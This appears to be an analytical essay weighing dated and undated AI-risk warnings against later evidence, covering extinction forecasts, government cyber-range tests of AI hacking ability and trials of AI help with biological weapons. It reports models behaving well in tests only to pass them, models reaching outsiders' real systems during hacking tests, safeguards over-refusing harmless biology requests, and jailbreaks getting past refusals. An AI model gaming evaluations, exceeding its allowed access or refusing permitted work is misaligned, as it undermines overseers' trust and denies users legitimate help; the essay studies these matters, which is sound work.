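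None of the replies met the standard. Some people suggested GPT-2 or The Future Society's compute threshold. Another said that the protest group StopAI had once claimed on its website that any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP risked a sudden extinction event, and had later deleted the claim. The essayist could not confirm this but did not find it surprising, and considered it the clearest case of crying wolf among the replies. Several people named Yudkowsky but cited no dated forecast.

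The essayist acknowledged the method's weaknesses. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the essayist's followers were on the advocates' side, so critics with a good example may never have heard about the request.

Critics could have cited Elon Musk, for instance. The New Statesman (2023) recalled that in 2014 he had put the risk of something "seriously dangerous" happening with AI within "the five-year time-frame. Ten years at most." Those ten years ended in 2024. "Seriously dangerous" is open to dispute because it is vague, but Musk was prominent and gave a date, and nothing on the scale he seemed to have in mind had happened by then.

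The essayist's standard, a specific prediction that events have disproved, is a bigger problem. Only a near-certain prediction can meet it, since one quiet year can't disprove a 10 percent chance of disaster. The standard therefore excludes most of what worried advocates say, because most of them talk in probabilities. Some of those probabilities were about the next model.

### Odds on the next model

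In an interview around the time of his TIME article, Yudkowsky explained why he was calling for a halt without waiting for GPT-5. He said he didn't know what GPT-5 would be like, and that GPT-4 had already gone somewhat beyond what he expected from that kind of AI. He also agreed that he gave "more than 50%" probability to the world surviving GPT-5.

So Yudkowsky thought that humanity would probably survive GPT-5. But "more than 50%" is a strange way to describe something you are almost sure of, and it allows for a risk of up to one in two. Defenders who say that he never connected GPT-5 with the end of the world are right about the article, but he did make the connection elsewhere. His forecast has not failed, because he thought survival was more likely and humanity survived. How much the forecast should count against him depends on how large he thought the risk was, which he didn't say.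 If he meant 40 percent, GPT-5's harmless release is real evidence that he was too pessimistic, but if he meant 2 percent, it is hardly any.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, helped start the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. He was more precise in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution*, a podcast recorded about four weeks after GPT-4's release, where he put the risk of a disaster that ends all life at "1 to 50% per generation". A generation here means ten times more training computation. The Future of Life Institute's *Special* episode with Tallinn has the same conversation.

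For a single figure, Tallinn took the geometric mean of the two ends of his range, 1 percent and 50 percent, which is about 7 percent. The host asked whether the world had just survived a 7 percent risk when GPT-4 was trained. Tallinn admitted that hindsight made him want to say no, but he thought going below 1 percent would have been unreasonable given what he knew beforehand.

If each generation carries a risk *r*, the chance of disaster at some point in *n* generations is

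1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

Tallinn thought that five or six more generations were possible before computation ran short, and that by then "we are more likely dead than not". His own figure doesn't support that. With *r* at 7 percent, the formula gives 30 percent after five generations and 35 percent after six, and it doesn't pass 50 percent until the tenth. Reaching 50 percent in five or six generations would require a risk of 11 to 13 percent per generation.

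Tallinn, a founder of the organisation behind the pause letter, had put a 7 percent probability on disaster at the next big step. In the last section's invented example, a pause was worthwhile if the risk exceeded one in 500, and 7 percent is 35 times that. Critics who sensed that the organisers were more frightened than the letter suggested were right about Tallinn, at least.

The record so far is a poor test of Tallinn's estimate. By Epoch AI's figures, Grok 3 took at least ten times as much computation as GPT-4, so the world had got through one of his generations by February 2025. If the risk is 7 percent per generation, the world would get through one 93 times in 100. He also said a tenfold increase was taking 6 to 18 months, but this one took 23.

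The mathematician Olle Häggström gave the warning closest to GPT-5's release. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), dated 6 August, the day before the release, compared OpenAI's chief executive to a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström said no reliable probability existed for a model release, but he judged current risk levels to be well into double digits. He seems to have meant AI development as a whole, since he discussed the danger of accepting even a small risk each time. If every new model carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

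Häggström wrote that paper when several generations of warnings had already passed without disaster, but he did not think this meant much. He thought existing models had caused no catastrophe mainly because they were not yet capable enough. That may well be correct, but it is hard to reconcile with a double-digit risk if that figure is meant to apply to the model about to be released.

### Can an undated warning ever fail?

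Critics complain that each year the world doesn't end, an advocate can say the dangerous AI has not arrived yet, and can go on saying so forever. The forum essayist, who took the advocates' side, admitted that Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates was either to his credit or "a ginormous cop-out", depending on your point of view.

Stuart Russell's answer is that the argument "isn't about imminence". He said this in late 2025, in one of the interviews introduced by Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the earth in 2067, he said, nobody would ask them to come back in 2066. Russell's reply predates GPT-5. In 2016 he co-wrote MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which quotes Nick Bostrom's statement in *Superintelligence* that an approaching breakthrough was "no part of the argument".

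The asteroid analogy is a good answer to people who think a distant danger can wait, but it doesn't answer the complaint about deferral well. Other astronomers could check the asteroid's calculated orbit long before the impact, and in 2067 everyone would find out whether the calculation was right. The AI safety advocates are more like an astronomer who says only that some asteroid will hit us someday and gives no orbit.

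Imminence also mattered more to some advocates than Russell's answer suggests. Most of the people interviewed alongside him said they now expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year before. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time," which implies that he had expected it sooner. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more careful, saying that AGI would be a huge deal even if it were only possible within the next 30 years. Critics can work out a specific year from that limit.

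Yudkowsky replies that nobody can calculate the thresholds in advance. Researchers have no theory that links a model's size to the point at which it could overpower people, and he wrote that a laboratory might pass a critical point without noticing. This is a fair reason not to name a year, but it doesn't excuse him from giving odds. Seismologists can't say when a fault will next produce a large earthquake, but they publish the chance of one within 30 years, and others can check roughly how accurate those chances were over many faults and decades. Tallinn's estimate shows that someone with much the same fears as Yudkowsky could give such odds for AI.

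Ignorance about thresholds should also make people less sure of the outcome. If nobody can work out what happens when, nobody can promise that the next model is safe, but that ignorance doesn't show that a superhuman model would kill everybody. Yudkowsky's confidence has to come from the other steps of his argument, which are open to evidence.

### What would count against the warnings

The TIME article would be most clearly refuted if someone built AI much smarter than people, without any great advance in controlling it, and people were fine. Yudkowsky wrote that everyone would die "shortly thereafter", so a few uneventful years would be enough. But as with any prediction of human extinction, people could only observe it failing, because nobody would be alive to record that it came true.

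Some earlier evidence is therefore needed, such as a long plateau in AI's abilities. Tallinn said that the danger he thought he saw ahead might turn out to be "a mirage and a false alarm" if progress levelled out and researchers needed new methods. A plateau would show that people had been wrong to treat superhuman AI as urgent, though not that it is safe. Few advocates have tied their reputations to a year as plainly as the forum essayist. The essay conceded that if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not emerged within ten years at most, by January 2035, it would be fair to say that the advocates had cried wolf.

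A breakthrough in identifying and shaping the goals of AI systems would be good news, but it wouldn't prove Yudkowsky wrong, because he warned about building superhuman AI without one.

The behaviour of existing models is the most disputed evidence. Suppose AI systems become steadily more capable and companies give them more freedom to act, but the systems show no tendency to deceive people or acquire power. An ordinary observer would count this against the third step of Yudkowsky's argument. Häggström would hesitate, because a clever enough model could behave well in tests to pass them, and he cites experiments suggesting that leading models can nearly do this.

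He has a point about tests that a model can recognise. But he also cites misbehaviour by present-day models as evidence that stronger ones will be dangerous. If bad behaviour today is evidence about superhuman AI, good behaviour must be some evidence too, at least when the model had a real opportunity to misbehave and no sign that anyone was watching. The critics are right to object when an advocate counts only the bad behaviour, because then a model's behaviour can support the advocate's theory but never weaken it.

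## The British adviser's two-year warning and the record on cyberattacks

On 5 June 2023 Matt Clifford, a technology investor advising the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said on TalkTV that AI could bring threats capable of killing many people, "simply from where we would expect models to be in two years' time". This was the most clearly dated warning of the year. The two years ended in June 2025, whereas the extinction warnings gave no date that has passed.

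Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to found start-ups, and chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. He was not a typical doomer, and in the same interview he said that AI might cure diseases and help countries become carbon neutral. He was also helping the government set up a taskforce on models like the one behind ChatGPT, so viewers had reason to think he knew what worried officials.

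### What Clifford said on television

The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, a report from the British news agency PA, has the fullest quotations from Clifford. In the near term, Clifford said, people could use AI to make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. In the long term, companies might build an intelligence greater than that of humans, which he compared to creating a new species. He thought the long-term danger was what had worried the signatories of the previous week's one-sentence statement on extinction.

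Clifford's two-year warning applied only to near-term threats, which he said "could kill many humans – not all humans". He placed the forecast that computers would surpass human intelligence in two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum". When an interviewer asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he answered, "I think it is not zero."

Clifford warned about what models would make possible by June 2025. He did not predict that anybody would carry out such an attack by then. He gave no odds, and "could" covers a wide range of them. But he was describing the capabilities he expected models to have, which is not how people talk about an unlikely worst case. If the models of June 2025 could not do what he described, his defenders can't say that he had only mentioned a remote possibility.

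He also attached a condition. The National (2023) quotes him as saying that "if we don't start to think about now how to regulate", the world would have very powerful systems in two years' time. Governments did start to think about it. That November, Clifford helped run an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. A week later, he told MPs at a hearing that the agreement was not binding and that companies could in theory withdraw from it (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Testing a model before release also doesn't make it less capable, so if the capability was missing in June 2025, the summit is not the reason.

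### How the headlines changed it

The Irish Times' headline was close to what Clifford had said, because it described the technology as helping to produce weapons that people would use. The Independent's headline, *AI could 'kill many humans' within two years, warns Sunak adviser*, left out the weapons and the words "not all humans", and so presented AI itself as the killer.

The Independent's headline also changed the meaning of the date. Clifford's phrase, "in two years' time", referred to when the danger might begin. The headline's "within two years" made June 2025 the date by which people might already be dead. Anyone could see in June 2025 that AI had not killed large numbers of people, but finding out whether Clifford was right required testing the models.

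Other outlets dropped other hedges. The National kept his condition but replaced "could" with "on track to", which turned a possibility into a forecast. Global Player's *The Prime Minister's adviser says AI could 'kill many humans'* combined the two kinds of risk, telling listeners that within two years AI could both overtake human intelligence and kill many people. RNA News' headline, *AI could outwit humans in two years, says UK government adviser*, attributed to him a forecast he had placed at the bullish end of predictions.

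Verdict, a business technology site, overstated the adviser's warning in one place and understated it in another. It told readers that society might have just two years "to save the world", then misreported the chance that humanity would not survive as "zero" instead of "not zero". Together, these errors made the adviser's position seem contradictory.

The journalists were not wholly to blame, since several of these articles printed the accurate quotations further down and "kill many humans" was Clifford's own phrase. The engineering institution IET reported that he complained the headlines did not reflect his views. On Twitter he stood by the substance of the interview but wrote that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". The episode does not seem to have hurt his standing with ministers. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's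 declared outside interests* (2025), he became the prime minister's representative to the summit two months later, and in January 2025 he became an adviser on AI to a different prime minister.

Critics have a better case against another of Clifford's claims in the interview, that people could use AI "today" to launch large-scale cyberattacks. It was about June 2023, so nobody had to wait two years to check it. Five months later, he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that whether anyone could use the models for such an attack was an open question, and that the risk from existing models was "relatively low". The later answer fits the evidence much better, since even in the spring of 2024 the best models could barely manage hacking exercises for beginners.

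### What models could do by June 2025

By June 2025 nobody had traced mass deaths to AI. That refutes the headline, but the interview was about AI's capabilities. The best public evidence on those comes from the taskforce that Clifford helped to set up. It became the AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and the government later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to reach hidden text. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. The first success therefore came no earlier than about two months before Clifford's date.

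These exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. To measure whether models can do that, the institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. No model completed the attack until April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, released several months after June 2025, both failed.

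Even a model that could finish would not have shown that it could kill anyone. Most cyberattackers steal data or money. To kill many people, an attacker would have to disable something people's lives depend on, such as a hospital's systems or a city's water treatment, and keep it disabled long enough for people to die.

The cyber half of the warning was therefore a false alarm for the stated period. A skilled criminal working with a model can do more than the model alone, but nobody has published a trial of how much the models of June 2025 helped people planning a lethal attack. Without that evidence, the possibility doesn't support Clifford's warning. The biological half depends on the same evidence as Anthropic's two-to-three-year warning about biological weapons.

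### The capability arrived late

How bad a mistake this was depends on what came next, and models soon improved faster than the institute's own specialists expected.

Ten months after the end of Clifford's two-year period, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps.

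Mythos could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. This simulation is more relevant to a warning about deaths because the attacker targets machinery. A month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

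The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path for the model to find, and its designers followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies. Building and securing it took five months. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken through in every run they completed, without human help.

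| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
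| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides running existing hacking tools, the models tested their own theories by experiment, and they wrote new tools or fixed broken ones. Institute staff had never observed a model doing this in one of their ranges.

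Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave them extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result does not show that someone could use the public version to break into a real company's network.

The lack of defenders matters more to Clifford's warning than the disabled safeguards do, since turning safeguards off is the right way to test a claim about capability. Nobody in the simulation responds when a model sets off alarms, whereas a company's security staff might cut it off within minutes. The setup error leaves some doubt about whether the models would have succeeded every time from the intended starting point.

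Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute had underestimated the pace of progress before. It tracks a "time horizon", the length of task that models can complete with a given reliability, measured in hours of a human expert's work. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

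The first estimate, a doubling every 8 months, implies growth of 2.8 times a year (2^(12/8)). The second, a doubling every 4.7 months, implies 5.9 times (2^(12/4.7)). Clifford expected too much too soon, but people who concluded from the quiet summer of 2025 that models would remain poor hackers made a larger mistake.

### Attacks on real organisations

Criminals and spies were using AI well before Zero Energy. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. That November it described a larger operation, in which a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few, with Claude doing most of the hands-on work. Both were serious crimes, but the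 attackers wanted money or secrets, and neither report describes deaths.

For most of 2026, attacks did not increase in line with the skills that models showed in tests. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. In late September the journalist Alexander Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had since issued security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

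That changed in the autumn. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that defends against hacking, said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic" frameworks, software that lets a model carry out a series of hacking steps by itself. Security professionals had designed these frameworks to test their own defences. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

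The NCSC published no count with its statement, so the size of the rise is unclear. It stressed that none of the weaknesses was new, that organisations could have prevented nearly all the incidents by following standard advice, and that the tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. The agency still called the result an uplift, because the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. For now they are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily.

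This falls far short of killing many people. It is closer to what Clifford told MPs in November 2023, when he said AI would worsen many of the risks but had not created them. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly traced mass deaths to an AI-assisted cyberattack.

Clifford also said in the interview that people should concentrate on learning how to control the models, "because right now we don't", and this remark has held up better than the two-year date. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Martin notes that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed. The developers had not meant to involve outsiders' systems.

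### Two ways to restrict a model

In 2026 two companies restricted access to models, in different ways, because of the models' hacking ability. One of them, Anthropic, held Mythos Preview back from general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. The decision revived the crying-wolf charge, including Gary Marcus's accusation of hype and the comparisons with GPT-2. Airbus Protect (2026), a security consultancy, was milder but told readers to look past the marketing, since every earlier wave of enthusiasm for machine learning in security had ended in a reality check.

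This time outsiders could check the company's claim almost at once. The AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and had run similar tests on models for years, so it could compare Mythos with earlier ones. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute's job was to find out whether the model was a real step up, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The institute found that it was a step up, by a clear margin. Within a week of the announcement, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the institute's analysis supported Anthropic's claim.

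Sceptics can reasonably question how much the restriction achieved. GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos on the institute's tests within weeks. The Decoder reports that the institute concluded cyberattack skills were a by-product of general improvements in reasoning, coding and working independently. If so, any strong enough general model will have them, and a company that keeps its own model private can delay their spread only briefly.

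When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it relied on safeguards to limit misuse. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through. The company also set stricter limits for accounts it considered high-risk. These safeguards don't prevent misuse of downloadable models, and the NCSC attributed much of the autumn's rise to hacking frameworks that attackers combined with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

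When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra that November, it rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level on its own scale. The institute's results supported that rating. The NCSC responded to them with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

The NCSC had already issued its own two-year warning in November 2026, when its *Cyber chief* announced that Britain was facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, or by November 2028. Clifford's warning was about capability, but the NCSC predicted attacks, so two years without any would count against the agency. However, hackers already use AI, and many of them probe power and water companies, so even a clumsy, failed attempt could be taken as fulfilling the prediction. Anyone who plans to hold the NCSC to its date should decide now how much damage an attack would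 have to do to count.

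## Anthropic's two-to-three-year warning about biological weapons

On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might help people carry out biological attacks within two to three years, so his forecast fell due between July 2025 and July 2026. Matt Clifford had given a similar warning on British television seven weeks earlier. Amodei also attached a condition about safeguards, which most people who heard about the warning never saw.

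### What Amodei wrote

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them to arrive. The short-term risks, such as bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy, already existed or were about to. The long-term risks would come from highly autonomous systems and, at the extreme, might threaten humanity. Amodei called these "at least potentially real" but thought them too abstract for legislators to tackle directly. He focused mostly on the medium-term risks, which he expected in two to three years. By then AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to use it for large-scale destruction, above all in biology.

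He got the timing by extrapolating. A system's power, he wrote, depends roughly on the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing 2 to 5 times a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 5.7 to 20 times a year. Two years at the slow rate give a 32-fold increase, and three years at the fast rate give an 8,000-fold one. This very wide range measures only the inputs to training, and estimating how much skill in biology they would produce required judgement.

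The judgement rested on Anthropic's six-month study with biosecurity experts. Making a biological weapon takes some knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and the researchers asked whether AI could supply it. They found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei gave no sample size, scores or comparison group, and offered senators private briefings instead. Secrecy makes sense on this subject, but it meant that outsiders could not check the findings. At least one other firm was studying the risk. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, told a Senate forum that December that his firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing leading models for biological misuse since February.

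Amodei then extrapolated to the systems of two to three years later and saw a "substantial risk" that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", AI could supply "all the missing pieces". He added that this could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large attack.

Amodei's warning was about capability, and he did not predict that somebody would carry out an attack by 2026. The warning has a fairly clear date and an explicit condition. Its weak point is the word "substantial", which could mean one chance in five or four in five.

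### How the condition disappeared

Amodei was the first to drop the condition about safeguards. According to the hearing record in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, he read out almost the same sentence but ended it with AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks". He then said that Anthropic had put mitigations in its own models and that private action was not enough. A listener could gather that safeguards mattered, but not that the forecast depended on them. The new ending was also stronger, since someone with the technical capability for an attack may still be far from able to carry one out.

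Before any witness spoke, the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said that several of them had put the timeline for the most severe biological dangers at two years, and that it might be shorter.

Reporters mostly followed the speech. Fox News quoted the spoken sentence and never mentioned the condition. The Washington Times (2023) began its story by saying that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons", presenting a risk as a certainty. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened by saying that AI was much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence and helping to produce weapons of mass destruction. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) was more careful and kept the word "could".

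Clifford could blame headline writers for much of what happened to his warning, but Amodei himself left out the condition on camera. He didn't invent the condition later as an excuse, though. It was in the written testimony he submitted before the hearing, which Blumenthal said he had read.

### Tests on paper

The first public trials in biology found little uplift. In January 2024 the research institute RAND reported on a trial in which small teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a large language model (LLM). Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same month OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically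 significant.

Those trials used 2023 models, so they can't refute a forecast about 2025. They show that six months after the hearing, models still couldn't supply the missing pieces Amodei had described.

By the spring of 2025 the written results looked very different. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, and includes many questions that an ordinary search won't answer. The best model beat 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it, even on questions in their own specialisms, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The test measures something close to the kind of knowledge Amodei had described. It is limited, though, because the model receives a well-framed question from an expert and picks out the correct statements from a list, whereas a beginner in trouble may not know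 what to ask.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on problems from eight sets related to biosecurity. People who had both the internet and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and the novices with models scored higher than the experts on three.

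The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice sets, and everyone knew whether they had a model. Still, an effect that large is hard to explain by enthusiasm. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' capabilities.

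### Novices in a laboratory

None of this involved laboratory work. Critics had said for years that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and can't easily write down, and that a chatbot would be little use to someone without it. The best public test of that claim began in the last week of June 2025, almost two years after the hearing.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received no protocols and no training except in safety and how to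 use a chatbot. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off so that the trial would measure what the models could do.

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent).

The trial's nine successes are too few to make this result a refutation, as sceptics took it to be. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. At the rates they got, the trial had roughly a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

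The more detailed results slightly favor the people with models. Of these, 68.8 percent succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, against 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the results afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The benefit is therefore probably modest rather than large. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

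At the start of the period Amodei had warned about, models could outscore virologists on written tests but barely helped beginners in the lab. Tacit knowledge seemed to explain the gap until November 2026, when researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing engineered pandemics, re-examined the chat logs and notebooks. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked at a task whose first step, choosing materials, could be done entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models had requested the right materials and only 12 of them (21 percent) had finished the task, which suggested that the difficulty lay in the hands-on work.

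The notebooks were evidence against this. Many people had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 out of 29 is 41 percent. The models had often given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and gave better answers to badly worded questions.

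This is awkward for both sides. It makes the models of mid-2025 look worse, because they failed at a task that required no manual skill. But it also means that some of the barrier was bad advice, which developers can fix, rather than a lack of practice. The reanalysis can't show how much, since nobody knows how many of the people with the wrong materials would have failed even with the right ones. A model's correct answer to an old question also doesn't show that it can help a real beginner succeed.

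Other SecureBio scientists dispute the barrier itself. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that people lump together skills of very different difficulty. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one, while learning to work out why an unfamiliar experiment failed takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

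The 2025 trial partly supports the view that novices can learn laboratory skills quickly. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to keep cells growing, far more than the researchers had expected. But only about one in fifteen of them completed the core sequence in eight weeks, even though the tasks were simplified and the laboratory and equipment were provided. Each skill may take weeks to learn, but an attack requires a series of them to succeed. A real attacker would also have to obtain the laboratory and equipment, probably in secret.

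### Safeguards for a danger nobody could rule out

Anthropic sorts its models by AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, Amodei described an ASL-3 model as one that could let an unskilled person do what would otherwise take, say, a doctorate in virology. Without safeguards, he thought, the number of people able to do highly destructive things would rise from tens of thousands to tens of millions. "We may actually hit that this year," he said.

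In May 2025, two months before the two-year mark of the 2023 forecast, Anthropic put ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4. According to a later Anthropic risk report, these include classifiers that check conversations as they happen, monitoring afterwards, limits on access, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model itself. The decision was based partly on company trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with access to models did notably better than those without, though trials of this kind had involved as few as eight to ten people.

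Anthropic has called the move "a precautionary decision". It had not established that Opus 4 could do what Amodei described, but the model did well enough on the company's tests that Anthropic could no longer rule it out. OpenAI reasoned the same way in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "High" biological capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe harm, though it said it had no definitive evidence that this one could. Three weeks later it did the same with GPT-5.

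People on both sides misread these decisions. A "High" rating given because there was too little evidence of safety does not prove that Amodei was right, and milder evidence found later, as in the laboratory trial, does not discredit the rating. The novices in that trial used several models, including Opus 4. A rule that required proof of danger would not take effect until somebody had come close to making a weapon.

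The companies' doubts grew toward the end of the period. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected users and Claude Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to everyone. By then it was using two thresholds. According to MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the company's assessments, the lower threshold, CB-1, covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using known chemical or biological weapons. The higher, CB-2, concerns new weapons. In its report on the model, Anthropic treated it as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

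*Behold Mythos!*, a news summary of the release, reports that Anthropic still found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop such weapons.

The safeguards also block harmless requests, because most people who ask about viruses are students, doctors and scientists. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, mainly to stop refusing harmless ones, though it still blocked riskier work in virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models repeated the June conclusion, again with some uncertainty. In November the company still offered two versions, a public model with strong biology safeguards and a less restricted one for life-science organisations that pass a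 check (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### No attack, and a company with something to sell

More than three years after Amodei's warning, nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to AI. This is the simplest argument against him, but it is weaker than it seems, because such attacks are so rare that a year without one is likely whatever AI can do. Suppose, hypothetically, that the yearly chance of a large attack was 1 percent and AI tripled it. The chance of a year without one would fall only from 99 percent to 97 percent, so observing one such year would barely help anyone tell whether AI had tripled the risk.

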